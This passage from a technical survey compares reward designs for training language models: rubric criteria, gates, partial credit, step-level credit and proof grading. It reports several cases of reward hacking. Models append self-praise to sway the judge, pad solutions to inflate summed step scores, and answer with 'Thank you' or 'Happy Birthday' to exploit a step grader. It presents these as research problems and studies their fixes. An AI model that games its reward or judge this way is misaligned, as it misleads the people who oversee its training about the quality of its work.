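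Adding the right criteria can also stop a model from praising its own work to sway the judge. In early experiments with the *AdvancedIF* method, the model learned to add remarks such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" In one example, a teacher asked for a few jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The model followed most of the jokes with a note on which requirements the joke met, then repeated the whole set with small revisions until the response was far too long.

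The researchers added two criteria to every prompt. The response should be free of artifacts such as lengthy self-evaluation, and it should not break off mid-sentence. In their experiments, these criteria and a judge fine-tuned on human verdicts together solved the problem. When they trained with an ordinary judge instead, the model once wrote a party invitation and then spent the rest of its response repeatedly counting the exclamation points and rewriting the invitation. The paper supports these claims with examples but gives no count of how often such behavior occurred.

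Under an all-or-nothing reward, a response that fails any added criterion, such as one against self-praise, gets no reward. If the reward were instead the mean of ten criteria, self-praise would lower it by only a tenth of the maximum. Self-praise would then increase the reward overall whenever it persuaded the judge to accept two criteria that the response had failed.

### When quality comes in degrees

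For many questions, no short list of requirements separates good answers from bad ones. Mentioning a rare side effect might improve an answer about a new medication, but leaving it out doesn't make the answer useless. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues argued for rubric rewards on such questions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). They trained models on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric, and compared several ways of turning the rubric into a reward.

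In explicit aggregation, a judge decides separately whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of those decisions. Each criterion's label sets its weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfall. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10, so nobody has to choose weights. A simpler version uses the same generic criteria, such as being concise, for every question and weights them equally.

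Explicit weights make it easy to see which failures a response can offset with points earned elsewhere. Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria weighted 1 each, two important ones weighted 0.7 and four optional ones weighted 0.3, for a total of 4.6. A response that fails one essential criterion and satisfies everything else earns 3.6/4.6, or 0.78. A response that satisfies everything essential and important but nothing optional earns 3.4/4.6, or 0.74. The response with the essential failure would then receive the higher reward in training. Raising the weight of essential criteria would correct this example, but a rubric with more optional criteria could recreate the problem.

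The best version improved on the usual alternative, in which a judge rates the response directly, by up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond. HealthBench consists of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains, so an increase from 30 to 39 points would count as 30%. Gunjal and colleagues also found that rubrics helped smaller judges agree better with human preferences. These results are a good reason to give the judge a rubric, but they don't show that adding up the criteria works better than multiplying them, because the comparison was with a direct rating.

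*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) compares a rubric reward with a right-or-wrong reward and an overall rating from a judge. The right-or-wrong reward, which was 1 for the correct result and 0 otherwise, left most groups of responses without a training signal. The judge's rating varied more but was noisy. The rubric reward, which added up yes-or-no verdicts on separate criteria, gave the steadiest improvement and the best result on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. However, it covers more than whether the result is correct, so part of its advantage may come from what it grades rather than from partial credit.

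Weighted sums also have trouble with criteria that are only useful together, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* addresses by grouping them.

### Gates for essential criteria

A gate before the weighted sum keeps optional criteria from making up for an essential failure. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, published by researchers at Huawei in May 2026, uses such a gate for questions about images. A typical question has about three criteria, each labeled essential or additional and weighted from 1 to 3. A program checks criteria with an exact answer, such as a time or a position in the image, and a judge scores the others at 0, 0.5 or 1.

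The method first spreads out the scores for each criterion within a rollout group. If a response earned the score s on a criterion, and the lowest and highest scores in the group were s_min and s_max, its new score is

$$\tilde{s} = \ell + (u - \ell)\,\frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

The lower bound ℓ is 0 if the worst response falls below a threshold and 0.5 if it doesn't. The upper bound u is 1 if the best response exceeds the threshold and 0.5 if it doesn't. The reward is then

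$$R = m_{\text{content}} \times m_{\text{format}} \times \sum_k w_k \tilde{s}_k$$

where the two m's are the content and format gates, each 0 or 1. One essential score below 0.5, or two below 1, closes the content gate.

Spreading out the scores helps with criteria such as copying text from a picture. Responses with one wrong character and with ten might both be more than 90% similar to the correct text, so their raw scores would hardly differ. With a threshold of 0.5, raw scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.50, 0.78 and 1.

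Because the gate uses the new scores, whether a response passes depends on the rest of its group. A response with a raw score of 0.95 on two essential criteria gets zero if another response reached 0.99 on both, but full marks on both if 0.95 was the best in the group. The gate can also be lenient when every response fails. If the raw scores on an essential criterion are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the new ones are 0, 0.17 and 0.5, so the best of the three failures just passes if it fully satisfies the other essential criteria. The model can then learn from a group where a strict gate would give every response zero.

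The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on three datasets and compared the method with a reward that checks only the final answer. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, the model scored 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 with the method, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 with the final-answer reward. It scored 73.5 before training, so the final-answer reward alone gained about 3 to 4 points, and the rubrics added another 0.8 to 1.7. The paper doesn't report a run without the gate, so the improvement may come from the additional criteria or the spread-out scores, and the gate could account for anything from none to most of it.

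### Credit for near misses

The rewards discussed so far mostly treat a constraint as either satisfied or not. A 101-word reply fails a 100-word limit just as a 500-word reply does, although the first is much easier to fix. Wen and colleagues compared the two plain rewards and also designed one that measures how badly a response breaks each constraint.

The judge measures the relevant quantity, such as the number of words in a paragraph. The distance d between this number and the permitted range, divided by a typical scale s for the constraint, gives the size of the violation. The score falls exponentially with it:

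$$r = e^{-3d/s}$$

If the limit is 100 words and the scale is also 100, a reply of 110 words scores 0.74 and one of 200 words scores 0.05. When a constraint applies to several segments, such as every paragraph, its score g is the geometric mean of their scores. If three paragraphs are perfect and a fourth scores 0.05, the constraint scores 0.47.

Averaging these scores directly would let near misses outweigh constraints that the response actually satisfies. For example, a response that narrowly breaks all five of its constraints, with a score of 0.9 on each, would earn 0.9. A response that satisfies four and completely fails the fifth would earn only 0.8. Wen and colleagues prevent this by giving all the broken constraints together less credit than one satisfied constraint. If a response satisfies m of its n constraints, the reward is

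$$R = \frac{m + \bar{g}}{n}$$

where ḡ is the average score of the broken constraints, or zero if there are none. The response with five near misses now earns 0.9/5, or 0.18, while the response with four satisfied constraints still earns 0.8. A response that satisfies more constraints always earns more than one that satisfies fewer.

To test whether this matters, Wen and colleagues also trained on the direct average. The table shows full-success rates averaged over the same four test sets.

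| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 40.2 | 41.3 |
| Partial credit, satisfied or not | 41.4 | 44.4 |
| Near-miss scores, averaged directly | 42.5 | 44.0 |
| Near-miss scores, limited to less than one constraint | 43.0 | 46.4 |

For the larger model, averaging near-miss scores without the limit was no better than ordinary partial credit, so the gain came from the limit. For the smaller model, most of the gain came from measuring near misses, even without the limit. The limit did not always help the smaller model, which scored 20.7% on IFHierBench without it and 18.8% with it.

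The formula guarantees the order of two responses but not a large gap between them. A reply that satisfies four of five constraints but exceeds the fifth, a 100-word limit, by one word earns 0.99, almost as much as a perfect reply. That reward is reasonable for an essay but poor for a form that rejects anything over the limit. The formula also weights all constraints equally, so a response can still make up for breaking an essential one by satisfying others.

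### Judges that are surer about some criteria

Even when criteria have equal weights, those on which a judge's scores vary more have more influence on the reward. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (November 2026) reports that trying to correct this by rescaling the scores, so that satisfying any criterion adds the same amount, makes matters worse.

The scores in this study compare the probability that the judge answers "yes" with the probability that it answers "no". A score of 4 means that "yes" is about 55 times as likely, and a negative score means that "no" is more likely. The researchers added up each response's scores and checked whether the totals ranked a group of responses by the number of criteria they actually satisfied. With a small judge, Mistral-7B, the totals ranked 75.3% of groups entirely correctly on one dataset and 14.9% on a harder one. Rescaling the scores lowered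 these figures to 70.3% and 12.4%, even though the researchers used the true labels to calculate the right scale for each criterion.

To explain this, they split the difference between the rewards of two responses, i and j, into three terms:

$$R_i - R_j = B + G + E$$

Here i satisfies more criteria than j. B is the difference that would remain if the judge separated good from bad responses by the same margin on every criterion, so it favors i. G is positive if the judge's margins are wider on the criteria that only i satisfies than on those that only j satisfies, and negative if they are narrower. E is the remaining noise in the judge's scores. Unequal margins can therefore help or hurt the ranking. The small judge ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when G was positive and 86.4% when it was negative.

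Rescaling removes G but magnifies part of E. Suppose that satisfying one criterion raises the judge's score by 20 points on average, satisfying another raises it by only 2, and both scores typically vary by 2 points because of noise. Dividing by the margin turns this noise into 0.1 for the first criterion and 1 for the second, where it is as large as the gain from satisfying the criterion. Huawei's method also stretches narrow ranges of scores, so it could have the same problem on criteria where the judge is unreliable. The risk is lower for scores that a program calculates.

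The study's own remedy is to clip extreme scores. The method sorts all the scores in each group, divides them into a low and a high cluster, and takes the median of each. It then raises any score below the low median to that median, and lowers any score above the high median to that median. Suppose response A scores 4, 4 and −4 on three criteria, and response B scores 15, −4 and −4. B has the higher total, 7 against 4, because of a single very confident verdict. The two medians are −4 and 4, so clipping reduces the 15 to 4. B's total falls to −4 while A's stays at 4, so A, which satisfies two criteria to B's one, now has the higher total.

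With clipping, the small judge ranked 77.2% of groups correctly on the first dataset and 16.1% on the second. Clipping raised the accuracy of a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, from 84.9% to 85.4% on the first dataset and from 37.0% to 42.1% on the second. The researchers then trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each, using the stronger judge and three random seeds per method. On WritingBench, the model scored 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training on the raw scores and 52.2 after training on the clipped scores.

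The experiments didn't include a model trained on plain yes-or-no verdicts. These verdicts did badly in the ranking test, largely because they produced many ties. With the small judge, they ranked only 31.4% of groups correctly on the first dataset. The test counts a tie as an error, but in training a tie only means the model doesn't learn to prefer either response. Yes-or-no verdicts may therefore work better as a reward than the ranking test suggests.

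The study also compared equal weights with one dataset's official importance weights. The official weights improved the ranking in four of ten settings, worsened it in four and made no difference in two. This is weak evidence about whether importance weights are useful, because the test's correct ranking ordered outputs by the number of criteria satisfied, which counts all criteria equally.

### Required criteria and their number

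An all-or-nothing reward makes every criterion a requirement, whatever its author intended. This suits a reply that must be valid code for another program to read, because one error makes the whole reply useless. It suits the medication answer much less well. If a rubric lists ten facts worth mentioning, a concise answer with the seven most useful ones would get no reward, just like a blank response.

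The chance of satisfying every criterion shrinks quickly as the number of criteria grows. The table gives this chance for a model that satisfies each criterion independently with the same probability.

| Success on each criterion | 3 criteria | 5 criteria | 10 criteria | 32 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 3% |
| 70% | 34% | 17% | 3% | 0.001% |

Amazon's conversations, with about three criteria each, are on the left of this table, and the writing prompts, with 31 or 32 each, are on the right. A model would almost never receive an all-or-nothing reward on the writing prompts unless it was already very good.

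But the number of criteria is a poor guide to which rule to use, because criteria differ in difficulty. The instructions in *ScopeIF* had about five constraints each, fewer than the six to ten criteria in *AdvancedIF*, yet the untrained models fully satisfied the *ScopeIF* instructions only about a tenth as often. The rate of full success on each prompt is more useful. A trainer can estimate it before choosing a reward by sampling a few responses, much as Amazon's team did to filter its prompts.

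## Can credit reach the step or part that earned it?

Most of the rewards compared so far are a single number per response, and GRPO normally applies the resulting advantage to every token. Partial credit therefore reflects how much of a response was right, but not which parts.

Suppose a model fills in only two invoice fields, the supplier and the total. In a group of four records, one has both fields right, two have only the supplier right, and one has both wrong. The table shows the advantages for a record with the right supplier and the wrong total.

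| Reward | Supplier tokens | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Each field credited separately | +0.58 | −0.58 |

The all-or-nothing reward makes the correct supplier name less likely along with the wrong total, and the mean changes neither. In the last row, the trainer compares each field's verdicts across the group and applies the result only to that field's tokens, so the supplier name becomes more likely and the total less likely.

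The model can still learn from one number per response, because the misplaced credit is mostly noise. The right supplier name appears in three records, including the perfect one, where the all-or-nothing advantage is +1.73. Its average advantage across the three is +0.19, while the wrong name gets −0.58. Training still favors the right name, but it needs more samples to do so reliably.

The noise grows with the number of parts. If a record has n independent and equally difficult fields, each field contributes only 1/n of the variance in the record's mean score. With 20 fields, 95% of the variance in the advantage on the supplier field's tokens comes from the other 19 fields.

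Crediting each field separately is easy here because each has its own tokens. It is harder when a mistake in one place causes a failure elsewhere, as often happens in mathematics.

### Step grades in mathematics

A solution to a math problem can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, or go wrong only in the last line. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained models on grade-school problems with two kinds of feedback, one based only on the final answer and the other on human labels for each step. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a mistake, a rate they called trace error.

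Final-answer feedback was enough to get a low rate of wrong answers, and it needed far fewer labels than step feedback. Getting a low trace error required step feedback or a learned reward model that approximated it. The best system got 12.7% of the answers wrong and had a trace error of 3.4%, compared with 16.8% and 14.0% for the best earlier results. Uesato and colleagues recommend final-answer feedback where a reliable and complete check exists, and step feedback otherwise. They also mention education as a setting where the reasoning itself matters.

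In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved to harder competition problems. They trained two verifiers, models that estimate whether a solution is correct, one on automatic checks of final answers and the other on human judgments of every step. Each verifier then picked one solution per problem from 1,860 candidates. The verifier trained on step judgments picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, and the one trained on final answers did so for 72.4%. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that this 8% relative gain is worth about as much as an eightfold increase in training compute.

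This result comes from using the verifier to choose among finished solutions, which is less demanding than using it as a reward. A model trained against a verifier will learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes. *DeepSeek-R1* lists learned step graders among its unsuccessful attempts, partly for this reason. DeepSeek's researchers also found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and harder still to tell whether one was right. Automatic labels weren't good enough, and human labeling didn't scale. They thought step graders were useful for ranking finished responses, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning.

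### Adding step scores or taking the lowest

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the trouble comes from how trainers combine the step scores. Reinforcement learning ordinarily credits each step with the sum of all rewards from that step onward. Any extra step with a positive score then raises the total, even if the solution didn't need it.

They use the minimum instead, so a solution scores only as high as its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one is credited with the worst step's score, because the earlier steps led to it. The steps after it get no credit. The table shows the credit each rule gives, before the trainer subtracts any average, for an invented solution that goes wrong at step 4.

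| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| 2. Announces a plan | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| 3. Names the unknowns | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 4. Makes an algebra mistake | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| 5. Simplifies the result | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 6. States a wrong answer | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

When step scores are summed, training reinforces the opening remarks and discourages the calculation. A model can raise its total by writing more opening remarks and never solving anything, as Cheng and colleagues observed. Repeating a step that scores 0.8 adds another 0.8 to the sum but leaves the minimum unchanged.

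To keep using standard code, which adds rewards up, they multiply each step's score rᵢ by a weight:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

Low scores get high weights, and as the temperature T approaches zero, only the worst step counts. At T = 0.1, the value they used, the algebra mistake in the example would have 88% of the weight.

They trained a step grader on the human labels that Lightman and colleagues had published and used it to train three open models on about 8,000 competition problems. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the run that added up step scores collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, its average over five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. The run that used the lowest step score averaged 49.3%, slightly more than the 48.3% from rewarding correct final answers. On one of the benchmarks, it matched the accuracy of the final-answer run with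 only about 30% as many updates.

Using the minimum delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. Around update 270, the model began to answer problems with "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing. The grader scores each step from the text up to that point, so the score can't reflect that no solution follows, and a polite remark contains no mistake to penalize.

Checking the final answers on a tenth of the problems made training much more stable, and this mixture reached the highest average, 53.3%. Most of its 5-point lead over final-answer training comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, a difference of nine problems out of only 40. The mixture also led by 3.8 and 2.7 points with the other two models, where the gains were spread more evenly. Adding step scores therefore seems likely to help modestly, but probably by less than 5 points.

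If every step is either right or wrong, taking the minimum step score is all-or-nothing grading applied to steps. Unlike a final-answer check, it also locates the failure, since the steps after the worst one are not penalized.

### What final results reveal about steps

A learner can sometimes work out the value of each step from final results alone, which makes step labels less important. Suppose a task has two stages, with methods A and B for the first and C and D for the second, and the recorded totals are 0.9 for A then C, 0.5 for B then C, 0.6 for A then D, and 0.2 for B then D. Although nobody graded the stages, A is clearly worth 0.4 more than B, and C is worth 0.3 more than D.

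Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove a general version of this. Their method looks for step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, then hands them to any algorithm that needs step rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the predicted value of a policy π is at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

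Here H is the number of steps, N is the number of recorded attempts, and |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures how well the recorded attempts cover what π does. It is the largest ratio of how often π takes an action in a given situation to how often the recorded policy did, so if π takes one action ten times as often and no other ratio is higher, C is 10.

C depends on single actions instead of whole attempts, which is surprising because theorists had generally expected learning from totals to require coverage of whole sequences. If a policy makes one choice twice as often as in the data at each of ten steps, the full sequence of those choices can be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as common as in the data, while C is only 2.

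Errors in the estimated step rewards might cancel, with one step too high and another too low. The proof addresses this by looking at situations that many attempts pass through. What happens after such a situation depends only on the situation, not on how the attempt got there. So if the error before it varied much between attempts, the errors after it couldn't cancel it every time, and the totals would fit badly.

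The theorem assumes that the total is a sum of step rewards, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the data cover the actions of every policy under consideration. An extension relaxes the last condition, so the data need to cover only the best policy. The bound also allows the number of attempts to grow with the cube of the number of steps, so a problem that is "no harder" in the theorists' sense can still require much more data.

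The coverage assumption causes the most difficulty for language models. When a model writes text, its situation is normally everything written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same situation. In their analysis of a related training method, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of actions then essentially becomes coverage of whole sequences. The guarantee still holds, but C may be enormous. The guarantee would be more useful if different openings could count as the same situation, for example because they prove the same lemma.

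A follow-up, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), studies learners that collect new attempts as they learn. It shows that totals are again almost as good as step rewards if a similar coverage measure is small. But step rewards can matter even when a task has only two steps. The paper constructs a family of two-step problems in which, with step rewards, the number of attempts needed grows with the square of d, the number of dimensions in the problem. With totals alone, it grows exponentially in d, because the task becomes as hard as a known problem in which almost every guess gets the same reward.

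Jia and colleagues also examine step rewards based on how much a step changes a model's success rate at finishing the solution from that point. Two of the methods that Prakash and Buvanesh tried use rewards of this kind. Jia and colleagues prove that, with exact estimates of the success rates, these rewards leave the best policy unchanged, whichever model finishes the solution. As with potential-based shaping, the changes along a solution add up to the final result minus a constant.

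Rewarding each step with the success rate itself, instead of the change in that rate, can favor the wrong policy. A solution that stays at a 50% chance of success for ten steps would get a total reward of 5, while one that reaches 90% after the first step and 100% after the second would get 1.9. Even rewarding the change gives no signal on problems that the finishing model never solves.

### Progress toward a known solution

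A reference solution can provide step credit on such problems. Progressive Point Matching, which Fu and colleagues published in September 2026, counts the intermediate results that a response reaches and credits them where they occur. The trainer divides each response into segments and credits each segment with the number of new results it reaches. If the running total after each of four segments is 2, 5, 5 and 6 out of ten results, the segments earn 2, 3, 0 and 1. Repeating an old result earns nothing, so a model can't earn more by padding its solution, as it could with summed step scores.

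The segment rewards add up to what the whole response would earn, so dividing the credit doesn't change which policies are best. These rewards measure progress, so a valid step that doesn't advance the solution earns nothing, even though it would satisfy a step grader that checks correctness.

Fu and colleagues analyze how much noise each reward puts into the training update. They consider tasks with n parts, each of which the model gets right with probability p once it has reached the prerequisites, and calculate the ratio of the average update to its random variation. Up to constant factors, and under some further conditions for partial credit, the ratio is

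- p^(n/2) for the all-or-nothing reward;
- 1/√n for partial credit applied to the whole response;
- √n for credit applied to each part separately, if the parts are independent.

The number of attempts needed to average out the noise grows with the inverse square of this ratio. With p = 0.8, going from 10 parts to 40 would multiply the attempts needed by about 800 under the all-or-nothing reward and by 4 under partial credit for the whole response. Under separate credit, the same change would cut the attempts needed to a quarter, because each attempt contains more parts to learn from. If each part depends on the one before, separate credit loses this advantage, but its ratio stays roughly constant as the task gets longer.

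Two synthetic tasks divided naturally into turns. One was a series of independent arithmetic puzzles, and the other was a chain of matrix operations. In both, separate credit's lead over the all-or-nothing reward grew with the number of turns, consistent with the theory. A third test used generated math problems without turns, so the trainer cut each response into four equal pieces, and a Gemini model judged how many intermediate results each piece had added. The table shows success rates for Qwen3-1.7B, in percent, by the number of steps on the shortest path to the answer.

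| Training reward | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| All-or-nothing | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Logical consistency of each segment | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Progress, applied to the whole response | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Progress, applied to each segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

On the shortest problems, applying the progress reward to each segment did worse than applying it to the whole response, and slightly worse than the all-or-nothing reward. It did better only on the longer problems. On the longest ones, applying the progress reward to the whole response was no better than all-or-nothing grading, so the gain there came entirely from assigning credit to individual segments. Rewarding logically consistent segments helped much less than either kind of progress reward.

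The gains were smaller on real competition problems. After training on a public set of hard problems, the model solved 45.9% of held-out ones on the first attempt, compared with 44.1% after ordinary GRPO. It also did better on problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament (37.9% against 35.4%), but worse on AIME 2025, a qualifying exam for the US olympiad (53.5% against 56.0%). A likelihood-based method that also used the reference solutions scored 46.1% on the held-out problems, so the progress reward wasn't clearly the best way to use those solutions.

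The evidence for the method is stronger on problems the model can't solve at all. Fu and colleagues chose problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 16 attempts with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Training on progress rewards gave the best results of any method they tried when they later allowed the model 16,000 tokens. Training with a limit of 4,000 tokens worked better than training with 8,000. They suspect that at 8,000 tokens the model could occasionally finish, so it learned to guess an answer early. At 4,000 it never finished, so it could get reward only for intermediate results.

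This method requires a reference solution for every problem and a judge that can recognize that solution's intermediate results in the model's reasoning. To test a judge, Fu and colleagues gave the model longer and longer beginnings of the reference solution and checked whether the judge's count rose with the actual success rate. A judge prompt chosen this way reached a rank correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for an ordinary rubric prompt.

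### Grading proofs

A proof has no final answer to compare with a key, so the grader has to assess the reasoning itself. Averaging scores across lines would work poorly, since a proof with 19 sound lines and one false one may prove nothing. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek's later work on writing proofs, scores the proof as a whole, giving 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if the argument is sound but has minor errors or missing details, and 0 if it has a fatal error or gap.

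This gives partial credit based roughly on how little repair a proof needs rather than how many steps are right. In code, the share of tests passed was a poor guide to how close a program was to a correct one, so grading the amount of repair directly seems sensible. That requires a grader with good judgment. DeepSeek trained a language model to match scores from human experts, and used a second model to check that the errors the first one reported were really in the proof. Without that check, a grader could learn to give the right score while citing errors that don't exist.

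Proof assistants such as Lean use a program, rather than judgment, to check every step of a proof, and they accept the proof only if every step follows. Passing this all-or-nothing check means every step is valid, so a learned step grader would add no information about correctness. It might still help a model find shorter proofs.

A proof checker usually reports where a proof failed, and a trainer could use this to avoid penalizing the earlier steps. But the reported line may not be where the mistake is. If a model states a false lemma on line 3 and fails to prove it on line 10, the checker will report line 10, although no proof of the lemma could have worked.

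### Tying rubric criteria to the text

Rubrics list separate criteria, so a trainer can keep them apart when calculating advantages. Suppose a group has two responses and the rubric has two criteria. If one response satisfies one criterion and the other satisfies none, adding the criterion scores before normalizing gives advantages of +1 and −1. They are still +1 and −1 if the better response satisfies both criteria, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference. *GDPO* normalizes each criterion's scores before adding them, which gives ±1 in the first case and ±2 in the second. It then rescales the advantages over the whole batch, which preserves the difference between the two groups.

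Adding up the scores for each criterion keeps more information about which criteria a response satisfied, but every token still receives the same total. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this misplaces credit by having a language model judge every step of 1,000 math solutions sampled from Qwen3-8B. Half of the solutions with a right answer contained at least one wrong step. In right-answer solutions, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in wrong-answer solutions, 49.9% of the steps were correct.

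Nearly half is a lot of noise, even though these figures describe single responses and much of the misplaced credit would average out over many. A correct step may also deserve no reward, for instance if it starts an approach that can't work.

In their method, a judge assigns each rubric criterion to the step where the response satisfies it. Criteria for standard good practice share a total reward of 0.8, those for optional insights share 1, and those for known mistakes carry a penalty of 1. The trainer adds up the credit for each step, compares the total with that of the same-numbered step in the other responses, and applies the result only to that step's tokens. All tokens also get the usual advantage from the final answer. The table shows average accuracy on six math benchmarks, in percent.

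| Training reward | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| Final answer only (DAPO) | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| Rubric score for the whole response | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| Rubric score for each step | 72.5 | 75.8 |

Switching from whole-response to step-level rubric scores improved results more than adding the rubric had. With the smaller model, the gains were largest on benchmarks with longer solutions, which fits the argument about noise, though six benchmarks are a small sample for a correlation. Repeated rewriting and rechecking of the same steps appeared in 26.5% of responses with step-level scores, compared with 48.1% with whole-response scores.

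Xie and colleagues also report that more solutions had both a right answer and entirely correct steps (46.7% compared with 34.5%). The comparison uses only one attempt at each of 30 problems, so these percentages correspond to 14 and 10 solutions.

Comparing steps by number is crude, because the third step of one solution may correspond to the fifth step of another. But without this comparison, accuracy fell to 56.8%, and the model ended up writing its whole solution as a single step. Normalizing the answer and rubric rewards separately mattered much less. Combining them before normalizing gave 72.1%, less than half a point below the full method. Xie and colleagues argue that separate normalization removes the incentive to game the rubric, but this seems too strong, since a response that wins undeserved rubric credit still gets a higher advantage.

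Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, tried a similar idea on questions about images. Each of roughly 50,000 training examples had about seven criteria, such as reading a chart value correctly. The judge decided whether the response satisfied each criterion and quoted the sentence that supported its decision. Credit went to all the text up to the end of that sentence, since earlier observations might have led to it. The advantage of token t was

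$$A_t = \alpha\, z(\text{answer}) + (1-\alpha) \sum_j \rho_j\, z(s_j)\, M_{j,t}$$

where z normalizes a score across the group, s_j is the verdict on criterion j, and ρ_j is its share of the weight. M_{j,t} is 1 up to the end of the quoted sentence and 0 after it. If the trainer couldn't find the sentence in the response, the credit went to the whole response.

In this case, where the credit went made little difference. The average score on four general and academic benchmarks was 66.25% with only a final-answer reward, 67.74% with a rubric score for the whole response, and 68.04% with separate credit for each criterion. Moving from whole-response to separate credit added 0.30 points, which could easily be chance, and it combined two changes, normalizing the criteria separately and limiting where the credit goes.

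Several differences might explain why Tian and colleagues gained so much less than Xie and colleagues. Tian's method assigns credit to everything before the supporting sentence, which is less precise. Its judge also saw only the response and the criterion, not the image, so any mistake in the criterion carried over into the reward. Xie's models had to number their steps, which made it easy to match a criterion with its text. Without that format, Xie's method scored 67.9%, about the same as training on final answers.

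*Rubric as Reward*, a smaller study of logic problems, reports that rewarding the same automatic checks as separate criteria worked better than merging them into one composite reward. Its best model, with 3 billion parameters, solved 51.8% of the 166 test problems, which is 6.6 percentage points, or only 11 problems, more than the baseline. Training improved performance on the criteria that a program could check but worsened it on those that needed judgment. Models with nearly the same accuracy could also differ a lot on individual criteria.

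### Withholding credit when a prerequisite fails

Credit can also go to a criterion that doesn't deserve it, such as a clear explanation when the diagnosis it explains is wrong. To prevent this, Lv and colleagues have a language model mark which criteria depend on which before training starts. During training, they reduce the credit for a criterion according to how doubtful its prerequisites are:

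$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \bigl(q_j + (1 - q_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\bigr)$$

p_i is the judge's score for criterion i, and the product runs over its prerequisites j, whose adjusted scores are q_j. The factor λ is the share of credit that remains if a prerequisite fails completely. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion doesn't apply without it. Suppose the explanation scores 0.9 but the diagnosis, a strong prerequisite, scores 0.1. The explanation's credit is then 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.25. A flat sum would use the full 0.9, and a hard gate would give the explanation no credit.

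They compared the three rules on medical, writing and legal benchmarks, averaging over three training runs for each model.

| How the rubric score treats prerequisites | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them (flat sum) | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Gradual reduction | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than ignoring the dependencies, probably because the judge makes mistakes and one wrong verdict on a prerequisite removes all the credit that depends on it. On cases labeled by people, the hard gate kept only 23% of the credit that responses deserved, while the gradual reduction kept 65% and still removed most of the undeserved credit. Other gates that rely on a judge could have the same problem, but a gate based on a reliable program, such as a check that code compiles, wouldn't.

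The dependencies have to be real for the method to help. When Lv and colleagues rearranged them at random, the medical score was 55.8, slightly below the flat sum's 56.7, while the correct dependencies gave 62.9. Human annotators judged about 92% of a sample of the dependencies valid, but they didn't look for ones the language model had missed.

The method still produces one number for the whole response, so it changes how much credit a response gets but not which tokens get it. A simpler alternative is to write the condition into the criterion itself, for example "explains the diagnosis, and the diagnosis is correct". With a flat sum, rewriting the criteria this way raised the average over both models from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half of the way to the full method's 73.3.

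## How should extracted records and lists be graded?

When a model extracts records or lists from documents or web pages, the number of parts may be unknown. An invoice form always has the same five fields, but a request to list every supplier named in a contract may have three answers or three hundred. The model can therefore leave out correct items or add incorrect ones. Grading code by tests involves no equivalent of the second mistake, because a program can't pass more tests than there are.

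The parts of an extracted record or list are also more often useful on their own than the parts of a program. A list of eight of the ten suppliers is worth having, while a program that works on eight of ten inputs may be worthless.

### Precision, recall and F1

Let S be the set of items that the model lists and G the set of correct items. Exact match is the all-or-nothing reward for lists: it is 1 if S and G are the same and 0 otherwise. Precision is the share of listed items that are correct, recall is the share of correct items that the model listed, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

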